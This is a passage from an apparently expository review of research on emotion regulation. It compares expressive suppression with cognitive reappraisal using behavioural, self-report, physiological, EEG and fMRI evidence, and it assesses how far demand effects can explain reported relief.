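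The average effect of suppressing expression (0.32) is close to that of reappraising the situation (0.36), but these averages combine ratings of feeling with bodily and behavioural measures. A person who keeps her face still succeeds on the behavioural measures by definition. A Penn State textbook chapter on emotion regulation lists the results for each kind of measure separately.

| Family | Reported feeling | Body | Behaviour |
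|---|---|---|---|
| Attentional deployment | Not reliable | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Cognitive change | 0.45 | Not reliable | 0.55 |
| Response modulation | Not reliable | −0.19 | 0.90 |

This is close to the pattern Gross found with the amputation film. Response modulation had a large effect on behaviour but no reliable effect on feeling, and it tended to make bodily responses slightly worse. Cognitive change improved reported feeling but had no reliable effect on the body. Suppression's harmful effect on the body is therefore real on average but small, and reappraisal's failure to calm the body was not limited to Gross's film.

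The meta-analysis can't rank the strategies precisely because its studies used different films, pictures and comparison groups. Augustine and Hemenover criticized its accuracy and generality in 2013. Miles, Sheeran and Webb replied in *Meta-analytic estimates predict the effectiveness of emotion regulation strategies* that the criticisms came from misunderstandings about which studies qualified and from disagreements over method.

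### Memory

Gross expected hiding an emotion to use up mental resources. If it does, people should remember less of what happens while they are hiding it. Richards and Gross tested this in three studies published in 2000, which Gross describes in his review.

In the first study, participants watched a film in which a husband tells his wife about an affair and their child begins to cry. Half suppressed their expressions and the rest just watched. The suppression group did worse on a surprise test of what they had seen and heard, and were less confident in their answers.

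The second study added reappraisal. Participants saw mildly or strongly upsetting slides and learned information about each one, such as the name of the person shown. One group reappraised by viewing the slides with the detached interest of a medical professional, another suppressed their expressions, and a third simply watched. In one test, participants picked the slide they had seen from four photographs, and in the other they wrote down the information that went with it. Reappraisers remembered as much of the information as watchers did, but suppressors remembered less. Suppression didn't reliably affect memory for the pictures. Richards and Gross suspected that suppressors were silently giving themselves instructions ("I need to keep my face still"), which would interfere with memory for words more than for images. Suppression impaired memory as much for the mild slides as for the strong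 ones, which supports the idea that the self-monitoring causes the impairment rather than the emotion.

The third study, on habits, had 76 people keep a diary of their emotions. Those who said they often suppressed their emotions recalled fewer of the episodes they had recorded. The correlation between habitual suppression and recall was −0.27, so suppression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variance in recall. The correlation for reappraisal was 0.05.

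The 2025 experiments give a much better estimate of the effect on memory. Participants heard words while looking at the pictures, and Greenaway and colleagues later tested their recognition of both. These are the average scores for words, including participants whom the main analysis left out. Including them made no substantial difference.

| Pictures and kind of reappraisal | Suppression | Reappraisal | Control |
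|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant, reinterpretation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Pleasant, reinterpretation (to feel worse) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Unpleasant, distancing | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Pleasant, distancing | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Suppressors recognized reliably fewer words than the control group in both experiments with unpleasant pictures, but the differences were tiny. In the first, reappraisers did just as badly as suppressors. The third experiment is closest to the 2000 study, because its reappraisers also took the view of a medical professional. They did about as well as the control group, as in 2000, but not reliably better than the suppressors. None of the four experiments showed reliably better memory for words after reappraisal than after suppression, though one did for pictures.

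Reinterpretation may be more demanding than distancing because a person has to invent a story while the words are playing. *Effects of Regulating Positive Emotions through Reappraisal and Suppression* (Ortner and de Koning, 2013) suggests another reason why the early results favored reappraisal. Those tests often asked about information connected with the upsetting picture, which participants could have used in their reappraisals. For example, someone who had thought about a patient's injury as a doctor would have had good reason to remember it. This could also explain why *Staying Cool when Things Get Hot* (Hayes, Morey and colleagues, 2010) linked reappraisal with better memory and suppression with worse memory, although the study had only 25 participants.

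In the 2025 experiments, people again mixed strategies. In the third experiment, participants told to reappraise by distancing rated how much they had suppressed at 4.63 on average, compared with 3.06 in the control group and 6.38 in the suppression group. In the first, where reappraisers had to think of a better meaning for the picture, their average was 3.54, close to the control group's 3.29. Telling people to "try not to feel anything" apparently leads many of them to hold their faces still, while telling them to find another meaning does not.

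### The other person in the conversation

The social evidence comes mainly from Butler and colleagues (2003). In the experiment, as Gross describes it, pairs of women who were strangers watched an upsetting film and then talked about it. The experimenters had secretly asked one woman in some pairs to suppress her emotions and one woman in other pairs to reappraise. In the remaining pairs, both women behaved naturally. Blood pressure rose more in the partners of suppressors than in the partners of reappraisers or the women in the natural pairs, and those last two groups did not differ.

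The partners did not know about the instructions, so their blood pressure can't be a demand effect, which makes it stronger evidence than the regulators' self-reports. The difference also can't come only from how much negative emotion the women showed. According to the Penn State chapter, suppressors and reappraisers both spent less time expressing negative emotion than women acting naturally, yet only the suppressors' partners became less expressive too. Gross expected suppressors to show less positive emotion and to respond less to their partners' feelings, and either might unsettle a stranger, but he says it isn't clear which aspect of their behaviour did so.

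A woman who reappraised but showed little emotion might have had the same effect on her partner's blood pressure as one who suppressed, because the partner was reacting to her behaviour and not directly to how she evaluated the film.

The social harm of suppression also varies with culture. In a later conversation experiment by Butler, Lee and Gross (2007), suppression did less damage when the women doing it held more Asian values, apparently because they remained more responsive to their partners. This fits the suspicion that unresponsiveness causes the harm, and it suggests that people can hide their feelings and still be responsive.

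### The Emotion Regulation Questionnaire

Gross and John developed the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire to study the effects of years of suppression, which an hour-long experiment can't show. It has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six measure habitual reappraisal, for example "I control my emotions by changing the way I think about the situation." The other four measure habitual suppression, for example "I control my emotions by not expressing them." Each person receives an average score for each scale.

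The reappraisal and suppression scales are almost unrelated. In *Regulation of positive and negative emotion*, Snyder, Heller and colleagues (2013) report that earlier correlations between them had not significantly exceeded 0.11. Their own correlations, from more than 16,000 people who answered shortened versions of the scales, were all below 0.08. Someone who often reappraises is therefore about as likely as anyone else to suppress often, so dividing people into "reappraisers" and "suppressors" misdescribes most of them.

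People with higher reappraisal scores report more positive and less negative emotion, greater life satisfaction and less depression. People with higher suppression scores report less positive emotion, poorer social support and lower well-being. Much of this agrees with friends' ratings of how much emotion these people show and how well liked they are, so the pattern cannot come entirely from some people describing themselves more positively.

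Friends' ratings don't show what causes what. A depressed man may suppress more because he has more sadness to hide. Someone whose colleagues mock any sign of weakness may be both miserable and guarded because of them. The statement "I control my emotions" also implies success, so a woman who tries to reappraise every day and fails might disagree with it. Part of the link between reappraisal scores and happiness could then arise because people who reappraise successfully score higher.

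People's suppression and reappraisal scores can also change with the setting. Snyder and colleagues surveyed people at Burning Man, a week-long arts festival in the Nevada desert whose organizers encourage "radical self expression." People reported suppressing their emotions, especially positive ones, less at the festival than at home, and reappraising more. They rated both settings while at the festival, so they may have exaggerated the contrast to fit the festival's ideals. Still, a high suppression score may reflect a person's surroundings as much as their character.

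Suppression is also less strongly correlated with poor well-being outside the Western populations in which researchers first reported the link. According to Snyder and colleagues, people in Eastern cultures tend to suppress more, apparently without the same harm. Soto and colleagues (2011) found that suppression was associated with worse psychological functioning among European Americans but not among Chinese participants in Hong Kong. One explanation is that hiding emotion helps people keep their place in stable social hierarchies. Another is that an unexpressive face worries people less in cultures where they don't expect others to show emotion.

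The physical effect of suppression may not follow the same pattern. More than half of the students in Gross's 1998 experiment were Asian American, and the suppression group still showed the extra sympathetic activity. But Gross did not separate students by ethnic background when comparing the groups, so the effect could have differed between ethnic groups.

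## Whether the feeling changes or only the report

The participants Gross told to hide their emotions looked calmer than they felt. Similarly, participants told to reappraise may report feeling better than they do, and most of the evidence that reappraisal works comes from self-reports.

### The multi-country trial

The largest set of ratings comes from the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run the same study in many countries. *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2021) reports the network's test of whether a short online lesson in reappraisal would make people feel better.

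Researchers randomly assigned 21,644 people from 87 countries and regions to one of four groups. Two groups learned to reappraise, using methods that *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* calls reconstrual and repurposing. Someone using reconstrual might think that most people recover from COVID-19 and that a vaccine is coming. Someone using repurposing might value the lockdown as time with her children. (These examples are invented.) The third group reflected on their thoughts and feelings, and the fourth responded as they normally would.

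The lessons reduced negative emotions about the pandemic and increased positive ones, according to a summary in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* gives effects of 0.59 standard deviations on positive feeling and 0.39 on negative feeling for a large recent study of reappraisal, apparently this one. If those figures are right, about 72 per cent of the people who learned to reappraise reported more positive feeling than the average person in the control groups, and about 65 per cent reported less negative feeling.

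Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so cheerful people couldn't have chosen to join the ones that learned reappraisal. The group that reflected on their feelings also did an exercise, so having something to do doesn't explain the whole difference. But only the reappraisal groups had just learned a technique for feeling better when they were asked how they felt, so they may have reported feeling better partly because they expected to.

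### The demand objection

A participant's rating can be written as

R = F + B,

where F is what she feels and B is everything else that moves her answer, including her guess about what the researcher hopes to see. Comparing reappraisal with a control condition gives

ΔR = ΔF + ΔB.

Comparison with a control condition removes any reporting bias that is the same under both instructions. It can't remove the bias that comes from hinting to participants that they should report feeling better, because the instruction to feel better is itself that hint. If average ratings of negative emotion fall from 4.0 to 3.4, the drop could come from real relief, from the hint, or from both.

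Participants' reports can be biased without anyone lying. A participant who can't decide whether to rate how bad she feels as a 3 or a 4 may settle on the 3 because she has just done an exercise that is supposed to help.

Asking people to strengthen their emotions as well as weaken them doesn't solve the problem, because each instruction still hints at the rating expected. In *Emotion regulation or dual task?*, a preprint by Sambuco, Versace and colleagues (2026), 107 adults used reappraisal to strengthen their response to some pictures and weaken it to others. For unpleasant pictures, their average intensity rating was 5.38 out of 7 when they tried to feel more, 5.10 when they simply looked and 4.79 when they tried to feel less. The ratings would also have followed this order if participants had felt the same throughout and reported what they thought was expected.

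Researchers could estimate how much the instructions influence the ratings by describing the experiment to people who don't take part and asking what ratings they would give. If these people predicted the same 0.6-point drop, the participants' ratings would be little evidence that their feelings had changed. A smaller predicted drop would suggest that participants were reporting something they had noticed in themselves.

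### Feeling bad and knowing that something is bad

Even a participant who ignores the hint may answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. *How Emotion Relates to Language and Cognition* credits Itkes and Kron with distinguishing affective valence, which is how good or bad a person feels, from semantic valence, which is how good or bad she knows something to be. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* gives the example of a person looking at a family photograph, who may say that she feels happy when she sees it or that it is a photo of a happy family.

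People's feelings about an event usually agree with their knowledge of how good or bad it is, so the two are easy to confuse. But a man whose brother died ten years ago still knows that the death was terrible, though he no longer feels what he felt at the funeral. Knowledge and feeling probably also differ in a participant who has seen 80 unpleasant photographs in an hour. She can still tell that the next one shows something awful, and she may keep giving high ratings although she hardly reacts. The same paper reports that when people rate a picture as both pleasant and unpleasant, their answers depend more on such knowledge and less on feeling.

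Reappraisal makes the confusion worse because it changes what the picture means to the participant. Suppose the participant looking at the people outside the church has imagined a wedding. Weddings are happy occasions, so she rates the picture 2. She may feel better, or she may only be reporting that the scene she now imagines is pleasant. In the second case, her feelings haven't changed, even though she has followed the instruction to find a new meaning and her answer is sincere and uninfluenced by what the researcher hopes to find.

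Asking participants both "How do you feel?" and "How bad is what the picture shows?" would help, but only partly, because many people use the picture to work out how they must be feeling. A measurement that doesn't depend on the participant's judgement would avoid both this problem and the hint.

### Five bodily measures

*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) pooled 68 studies in which healthy adults were told to reduce a negative emotion. It analysed each bodily reaction separately, whereas earlier reviews had often averaged them all together. The table gives its results for five measures. A negative effect means a smaller reaction than in the control condition. Arousal is how stirred up someone is, whether pleasantly or not.

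| Measure | Mainly follows | How fast it changes | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frowning muscle | Valence | Within about a second | −0.32 | −0.55 to −0.10 | 9 |
| Startle blink (any strategy) | Valence, perhaps arousal | Within a fifth of a second | −0.62 | −1.02 to −0.22 | 5 |
| Skin conductance level | Arousal | Over several seconds | −0.07 | −0.21 to 0.08 | 26 |
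| Heart rate | Valence, movement, effort | Over several seconds | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 | 28 |
| Pupil size | Arousal, mental effort | Over several seconds | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.31 | 8 |

All the figures are for reappraisal except the one for startle.

### The frowning muscle

The corrugator supercilii muscle draws the eyebrows together. Electrodes on the skin above the brow detect its activity even when no frown is visible. It becomes more active when people see something unpleasant and less active when they see something pleasant, so its activity reflects whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, not just how strong it is.

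Reappraisal reduced its activity in eight of the nine samples that Zaehringer and colleagues found. With only nine small samples, the size of the effect remains very uncertain, but the results are more consistent than those for skin conductance or pupil size.

In *Temporal dynamics of negative emotion regulation*, Kreibig and Gross (2025) examined when the muscle relaxes. Participants looked at an unpleasant picture for eight seconds. The researchers then told them to keep viewing it, give it a neutral meaning or give it a positive one, and gave them another eight seconds to do so. The researchers also recorded the zygomaticus major, the cheek muscle that produces a smile.

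| Instruction | Frowning muscle | Smiling muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep viewing | Stays active | Stays quiet |
| Find a neutral meaning | Relaxes from 1.5 seconds | No change |
| Find a positive meaning | Relaxes from 1 second | Becomes active from 3.5 seconds |

With the positive instruction, the frown eased two and a half seconds before the smile began. That makes sense if people first have to set aside the unpleasant meaning and then need a few seconds to think of a pleasant one. A participant who merely wanted to look cooperative would have had no obvious reason to wait.

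But people can move both muscles at will, as the suppressors in Gross's experiment showed. A participant who thinks she should look less upset can relax her forehead, and one who thinks she should look pleased can smile. So facial activity is harder to fake than a rating only because most participants don't know which muscles matter or when.

Concentration is a less likely explanation. People tend to frown when they think hard, so effort should hide the effect of reappraisal rather than produce it. In *Emotion regulation in heavy smokers*, 65 participants used reappraisal to reduce their response to pictures. Their brow activity fell when the pictures were unpleasant and rose when they were pleasant, whereas effort alone would have raised it both times. Distraction would explain both results, though, because someone who stops thinking about the picture should frown less at a wound and lose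 the relaxed brow that goes with a picture of a puppy.

The same participants reported feeling more aroused when they tried to reduce their response to pleasant pictures than when they tried to maintain it. If they had just been giving the answer that the word "decrease" suggested, they would probably have reported less arousal. This is one result from one study, but it is hard to explain as a demand effect.

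### The startle blink

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, more strongly when they are looking at something unpleasant and less strongly when they are looking at something pleasant. In a typical experiment, a participant regulates her response to a picture, and a burst of noise comes at a moment she can't predict. Electrodes under her eye record how strongly the muscle around it contracts, and researchers take the peak between about 20 and 150 milliseconds after the noise. Because she has no time to decide how hard to blink, this is the one of the five measures that best guards against bias from participants who only want to please.

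Blink strength also showed the largest effect. Participants who tried to feel less blinked less strongly, by 0.62 standard deviations on average. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of reappraisal, because participants in all five samples could choose whichever strategy worked best for them. The experimenters told participants not to create a different emotion or think about something unrelated to the picture, but had no way to check whether they obeyed.

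The control condition may also make the reduction look bigger than it is. In four of the five samples, it required participants to *maintain* the emotion they felt, and someone who works at staying upset may blink harder than someone who is just looking. In the fifth sample, of 61 people, the control condition only required participants not to regulate their emotion. The effect in that sample was −0.47, which is still substantial and is probably the fairest single estimate.

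Some researchers have found that the startle blink follows arousal more than valence when people regulate their emotions. If so, a weaker blink would show that the participant was less aroused, perhaps because she was thinking about the picture less, but it wouldn't show that she had come to interpret the picture more positively.

### Sweat and heartbeat

Skin conductance is hard to control deliberately, so it could help check what people say they feel. Across 26 samples, reappraisal had almost no average effect on it. Results ranged from a large decrease (−0.87) to a very large increase (1.13), and about 71 per cent of the variation between samples reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Brief skin responses to single pictures, which researchers score separately, showed no reliable change either.

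An average near zero would result if reappraisal had no effect on arousal, or if it calmed people while the effort of reappraising aroused them, with the stronger effect varying between experiments. Koriat and colleagues suggested the second explanation in 1972. Fifty years of further recordings haven't settled the matter, partly because laboratories compute skin conductance in so many ways. Zaehringer and colleagues found that some studies measured a baseline before the instruction, some after it, some during neutral stimuli, and some not at all.

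Single studies can therefore look very convincing. In *The Role of Cognitive Control in Older Adult Cognitive Reappraisal*, detached reappraisal lowered heart rate and skin conductance compared with a separate block of pictures, and heart rate correlated with how people felt (r = 0.35). The paper reports effect sizes of 0.78 and 1.55 for the two measures, but applying the usual formula for within-person comparisons to its *t* statistics gives values about half as large. Skin conductance also drifts as people get used to an experiment, so the order of the blocks can affect any comparison between them.

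Heart rate fell reliably in the pooled data, but by only 0.09 standard deviations. At that size, about 54 per cent of people who reappraised would have a lower heart rate than the average person in the control condition, compared with 50 per cent if reappraisal had no effect. The true effect may be even smaller, because the smaller studies found systematically different effects from the larger ones, a common sign that researchers publish small studies mainly when the results are striking.

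The average effect of suppression on heart rate was also −0.09, although it was not statistically reliable. A researcher could not tell from a slowing of that size alone which of the two strategies a participant had used. People can also slow their hearts by breathing more slowly or sitting still.

The pooled results only partly support the claim that suppression arouses the body. Suppression made fingers colder, as expected with arousal, but it also lowered average blood pressure and made breathing shallower. It reliably increased skin conductance only when the comparison group had no instruction about their emotions.

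Other measurements of the heart and blood vessels may work better. Total peripheral resistance, the resistance the heart has to overcome to push blood around the body, tends to fall when people face a task they feel equal to and rise when they feel threatened. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* collects figures from studies in which people learned to see their stress as helpful before a demanding task. These studies found medium to large effects, between 0.44 and 0.90, on cardiovascular patterns of this kind. However, the participants reappraised their own racing hearts rather than a photograph. Zaehringer and colleagues also found too few such studies to pool.

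### Pupils and gaze

Pupils widen when people are aroused and when they think hard. Reappraisal widened them slightly on average, but not reliably, and the direction varied between studies. Bebko and colleagues found smaller pupils during reappraisal, which they took as a sign of reduced arousal. Urry, van Reekum and their colleagues found larger pupils and attributed this to the mental effort of reappraisal.

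Either interpretation could be right for the experiment it came from. But if researchers can take a smaller pupil as evidence that reappraisal calmed someone and a larger pupil as evidence of the effort of reappraising, no result could count against reappraisal. They would have to say beforehand which change they expect, or measure the effort separately, for example by giving some participants an equally hard task unrelated to emotion.

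Pupils also respond to light, so their size depends on which part of the picture a person is looking at. Gaze affects every other measure too. A participant can make a photograph of a wounded man less upsetting by looking at the wall behind him, and she would then frown less, blink less strongly at the noise and honestly report feeling better. The hidden video in Gross's experiment ruled out closed eyes and turned heads, but video of a person's face can't show which part of a picture she is looking at. Laboratories need an eye tracker to check that participants look at the wound for as long when they reappraise as when they just view the picture.

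### The late positive potential

The late positive potential (LPP) is a slow brain wave that begins about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears and can last several seconds. Researchers measure it by averaging the electrical activity at the top and back of the scalp over many trials. People can't make their LPP smaller simply by deciding to. But it grows for pleasant pictures as well as unpleasant ones, so its size shows how much a picture matters to the viewer, not whether she likes it.

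Hajcak and Nieuwenhuis's *Reappraisal modulates the electrocortical response to unpleasant pictures* (2006) was one of the first studies to test reappraisal using the late positive potential (LPP). According to *Is reappraisal always effective in modifying emotional reactions in females?*, participants reinterpreted unpleasant pictures to reduce their negative response, and their LPP was smaller from 200 to 1,800 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The reduction was larger in people who reported a greater drop in emotional intensity. This seemed to answer the demand objection, since merely pretending to feel better would not be expected to reduce the LPP.

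Many later studies also found a smaller wave. *Mapping the Digital Mind*, a 2026 meta-analysis, puts the average effect at −0.65 across 14 studies with 824 people, but the figures used to calculate it probably contain an error, because the studies' results agree too closely. Even if all 14 studies had measured exactly the same effect, random variation should have given a value of about 13 on the statistic that measures the spread of results. The reported value is 0.93, and chance would produce a value that low less than once in 100,000 times.

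Not all studies find that reappraisal reduces the LPP. *Neural characteristics of cognitive reappraisal success and failure* lists some that found no effect and describes more recent ones in which the LPP grew when people began to reappraise as the picture appeared. The proposed explanation for the larger LPP is effort, as it was for the larger pupils.

Distraction also reduces the LPP. Xie, Lu and Xie (2025) found that when people faced social rejection, distraction reduced it more than reappraisal did. A meta-analysis of 48 studies by Zou and colleagues (2026), which Sambuco and colleagues cite, found similar reductions for reappraisal, distraction and suppression.

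### Supplying the new meaning

Thinking up a new story about a picture takes attention away from the picture. A smaller brain wave during reappraisal could therefore come from this distraction rather than from the new story. Foti and Hajcak, in *Deconstructing Reappraisal* (2008), separated the two by giving participants a description before each picture, so they didn't have to invent one. Lazarus and Alfert had introduced their film in the same way.

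The late positive potential (LPP) was still smaller when the description made an unpleasant picture seem more neutral. Since participants read a description in every condition, the effort of making one up can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that a change of meaning alone can reduce the LPP. It doesn't show that participants reappraised the pictures themselves, because Foti and Hajcak supplied the descriptions.

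Studies of children have given mixed results. *The Late Positive Potential as a Reliable Neural Marker of Cognitive Reappraisal* reviews one with 20 children aged 5 to 10, in which neutral interpretations reduced the wave for everyone except girls of 5 and 6. In another, with 32 children aged 5 to 7, the wave was about the same size after a reassuring story as after a negative one. Young children may not keep a story in mind well enough for it to change how they see a picture, but the samples were small and the children fidgeted.

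Wang and colleagues also supplied the meanings in their disgust experiment, which compared reconstrual with repurposing. Students saw each picture with a sentence for 12 seconds, then alone for three. The ratings and the LPP come from the second showing, when there was nothing to read. The table gives the disgust ratings and the average wave over the front of the head between two and three seconds.

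| Sentence | Disgust (1 to 9) | LPP (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant description | 5.73 | 2.96 |
| Reconstrual | 5.12 | 3.12 |
| Repurposing | 4.97 | −0.63 |

Only repurposing lowered the wave. After reconstrual, the students said they were less disgusted, but their brains responded to the picture as they had after an unpleasant description.

Semantic valence would explain this. The reconstrual sentence about fading marks on healing skin implies that things are getting better, which gives the student a reason to call the picture less disgusting, but she is still looking at a rash, whereas the sentence about a traveller's tattoos gives her something else to see. Alternatively, the students may have felt less disgust after reconstrual even though the picture held their attention as firmly as before. With 31 participants, the contrast could also be partly due to chance. The experiment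 does show that a rating can drop by 0.6 points without any visible change in the LPP.

### Trying to feel more

Another way to separate emotion from effort is to ask people to use reappraisal to feel *more*. They still have to think up a story, but their emotion should now move in the other direction. Let V be the size of the wave when someone just looks, E the effect of changing her emotion and L the amount by which the extra mental work shrinks the wave. Then:

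Trying to feel less: V − E − L

Trying to feel more: V + E − L

Half the difference between these two conditions equals E, and the difference between V and their average equals L. If reappraisal changes emotion, E should be greater than zero.

Sambuco and colleagues ran this experiment with the 107 adults whose ratings had followed the instructions closely. Each person saw a picture for one second, was told to look, feel more or feel less, and then saw the same picture again for two seconds. The LPP between 400 and 800 milliseconds was smaller when people were told to feel more or less than when they were told to look. In the terms above, L was about 0.45 microvolts and E was practically zero.

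Sambuco and colleagues then looked for any other trace of the instruction in brain activity. A computer program trained on data from all 129 sensors could identify whether a person was viewing an emotional or neutral picture with 75 per cent accuracy. It could not reliably identify whether the person was trying to feel more or less at any moment in the first second. People who reported large changes in intensity did not show larger differences in the wave (the correlation was 0.06). They conclude that earlier researchers mistook mental work for emotional control, and that demand effects may explain the ratings.

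The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the calculation assumes that both instructions are equally hard to follow. If making a picture more upsetting took more effort than making it less upsetting, the extra effort would shrink the wave and could mask a real increase in emotion.

The ratings also differed by only 0.6 points between trying to feel more and trying to feel less. Unpleasant pictures scored about 1.5 points above neutral ones, and that gap went with a difference of about half a standard deviation in the LPP. If the LPP changed in proportion to the ratings, the instructions should have produced a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which is right at the edge of the range the data allow. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

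Timing may matter as well. In the disgust experiment, repurposing had its clearest effect after the first second, which was later than the period Sambuco and colleagues examined. All their participants were daily smokers who had already seen each picture once. Earlier work by Moser and colleagues, also described in *Is reappraisal always effective in modifying emotional reactions in females?*, found that the LPP grew when people tried to feel more and shrank when they tried to feel less, as the emotional account predicts. The effect began at about 400 milliseconds and lasted several seconds. Mental work alone can't produce that pattern. Sambuco and colleagues' study is large for this field, but it is a single preprint and doesn't cancel the earlier result. It does show that a smaller LPP is poor evidence that anyone felt less if the experiment had no "feel more" condition, and most experiments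 don't have one.

### How much of the demand objection survives

The simplest form of the demand objection holds that reappraisal changes only what people report. The startle blink makes that hard to believe. People who try to reduce their response to a picture blink less strongly at a noise they can't predict, and the blink happens too quickly for them to control it just to be helpful. The relaxed brow is weaker evidence against the objection, because people can relax it on purpose. The smaller LPP after a supplied description is also evidence against it, because participants couldn't produce that change by altering their ratings.

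A weaker objection remains, which is that some of the change in ratings may be real while the rest comes from the hint. No bodily measure shows the proportions. The effect on the frowning muscle can't simply be subtracted from the effect on ratings, because a standard deviation of muscle activity isn't the same quantity as a standard deviation of reported sadness. The reconstrual sentences and the 2026 preprint both include ratings that changed without a corresponding change in the brain wave. The multi-country trial's evidence for relief consists of self-reports, so the hint could account for a small or large share of the reported relief.

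The measures that are hardest to fake also tend to be poor at identifying reappraisal. A participant who counted the bricks in the church wall instead of reinterpreting the funeral would still blink less strongly, have a smaller late positive potential (LPP), and honestly give a lower rating. Her blink and LPP can help show that she wasn't just telling the experimenter what he or she wanted to hear, but not that she had come to see the funeral differently.

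The disagreement between measures is most troublesome when researchers want to know whether a particular person feels better. Hajcak and Nieuwenhuis found that people who reported more relief also showed a smaller LPP, but Sambuco and colleagues found no such link in 107 people. If the second result holds, experimenters can't use the LPP to tell which participants felt better and which only said they did. Zaehringer and colleagues recommend recording several bodily signals at once, hoping that each strategy produces its own combination. That would work only if reappraisal produced a different combination from distraction, such as counting bricks, and for most of these signals researchers haven't compared the two often enough to know. Zaehringer and colleagues found only six samples that measured skin conductance during distraction, and too few to pool for any other signal.

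## What brain imaging shows about reappraisal

A woman who counts the bricks in the church wall and a woman who imagines a wedding may blink equally weakly at a sudden noise. Their brain activity must still differ, because one is counting and the other is making up a story. Researchers have used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to look for such differences for more than 20 years.

### What the scanner measures

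Active nerve cells use oxygen, and within seconds nearby blood vessels deliver more of it than the cells need. Blood that carries oxygen differs magnetically from blood that has given it up, and the scanner detects this difference. fMRI thus measures a change in blood supply that follows nerve activity and peaks about five seconds later. It measures this change separately in well over 100,000 voxels, blocks of tissue two or three millimetres across.

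The signal has no natural zero, so researchers subtract one condition from another. The picture task allows two useful subtractions:

G = looking at unpleasant pictures − looking at neutral pictures

R = reappraising unpleasant pictures − looking at unpleasant pictures

G is the brain activity that an unpleasant picture adds, which researchers call emotion generation. R is the activity that the instruction to reappraise adds. When researchers say that a region is active in reappraisal, they usually mean that R is above zero there. The new interpretation accounts for only part of R, because participants also have to remember the instruction, search for ideas and talk silently to themselves, and they may move their eyes differently.

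### The prefrontal brake

*Rethinking Feelings* (Ochsner, Bunge and colleagues, 2002) reported one of the first brain imaging experiments on reappraisal, with 15 women. Reappraisal lowered the women's ratings of how bad they felt. It raised activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that people also use to hold information in mind and choose between responses. It also lowered activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that responds strongly to threats. Women with a larger rise in activity in the lower outer (ventrolateral) prefrontal cortex tended to have a larger drop in the amygdala.

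Ochsner and Gross (2007) drew on this and similar studies to develop a working model in which one set of brain regions appraises things emotionally and another exerts control. Ochsner (2007) attributes successful regulation to the interaction between the two sets. In the version that reached textbooks, the prefrontal cortex reduces activity in the amygdala.

The upper outer (dorsolateral) prefrontal cortex is one of the regions most often active in reappraisal, but it is unlikely to act as a simple brake on the amygdala because the two have few direct connections. *Neural Basis of Anticipatory Anxiety Reappraisals* concludes that any influence it has on the amygdala is probably indirect.

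Reappraisal may also involve more than one brain pathway. Wager (2008) pointed out that most studies had related emotion to one brain region at a time, which can't reveal pathways that work side by side. In his group's analysis of 30 people, ventrolateral prefrontal activity was associated with more relief through a region involved in reward, and with less relief through the amygdala. Together, the two pathways accounted for about half of the variation between people in reported relief. This suggests that the same prefrontal region can help create an emotion as well as calm it.

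### Two routes to the amygdala

Researchers have proposed two indirect routes. One runs through the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which sits low in the frontal lobe near the midline. This region is well connected to the amygdala and helps people and animals learn that something they feared is now safe. On this account, the outer prefrontal regions activate the ventromedial region, which then inhibits the amygdala.

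The alternative is that the amygdala responds less because its input has changed, not because anything inhibits it. The prefrontal cortex would help the participant find and hold on to a different interpretation, and the temporal lobe, which stores much of what people know about the meaning of things, would come to represent the scene as a wedding.

Buhle, Silvers and colleagues (2014) compared competing accounts of how reappraisal works in *Cognitive Reappraisal of Emotion*, a meta-analysis of 48 imaging studies. Reappraisal consistently raised activity in prefrontal and parietal control regions and in the outer temporal lobe, but not in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. It consistently lowered activity only in the amygdala. They concluded that reappraisal works by changing the meaning a person gives a situation.

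*Executive and semantic processes in reappraisal of negative stimuli*, which pooled 21 studies with 437 participants, also found more activity in the temporal lobe and less in the amygdala during reappraisal. The two reviews drew on much of the same literature, so their agreement adds little evidence. *The neural basis of explicit and implicit emotion regulation*, a more recent meta-analysis, found more activity in temporal and lower frontal regions when people regulated their emotions deliberately than when they did so without meaning to.

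The evidence against the ventromedial route is weaker than it looks. Meta-analyses of this kind mostly pool the locations where studies reported a clear effect, so they can miss a region that was active. The ventromedial region also lies just above air-filled spaces in the skull, which distort the scanner's signal.

The evidence for the meaning route has a different weakness. The temporal and lower frontal regions are also active during language use, and reappraising usually involves composing a sentence. These regions might be just as active if a participant silently recited "It was one opening among dozens" without believing it. A better comparison would have people compose sentences about the picture that don't change its meaning, such as descriptions of its colours.

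### Four patterns across three conditions

Even a perfect map of R would mix regions that respond only during reappraisal with regions that already respond to an unpleasant picture and respond more when the viewer reappraises it. Ke Bo, Tor Wager and colleagues (2024) separated them by using G and R together in two sets of scans, from 182 and 176 people. Dartmouth (2024), where Bo and Wager work, describes the study as one of the first to separate the brain activity involved in generating an emotion from that involved in regulating it.

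To say that a region responds only in reappraisal, researchers have to show that it doesn't respond to unpleasant pictures otherwise. An ordinary significance test can't do this, because a non-significant result may just mean that the study was too small. He, Cohen and colleagues, in *Comparing the Neural Bases of Self- and Social-Reappraisal*, explain that a claim of selectivity needs evidence for an effect in one comparison and evidence for no effect in the other. Bo and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which can supply both:

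BF = P(data | there is an effect) / P(data | there is no effect).

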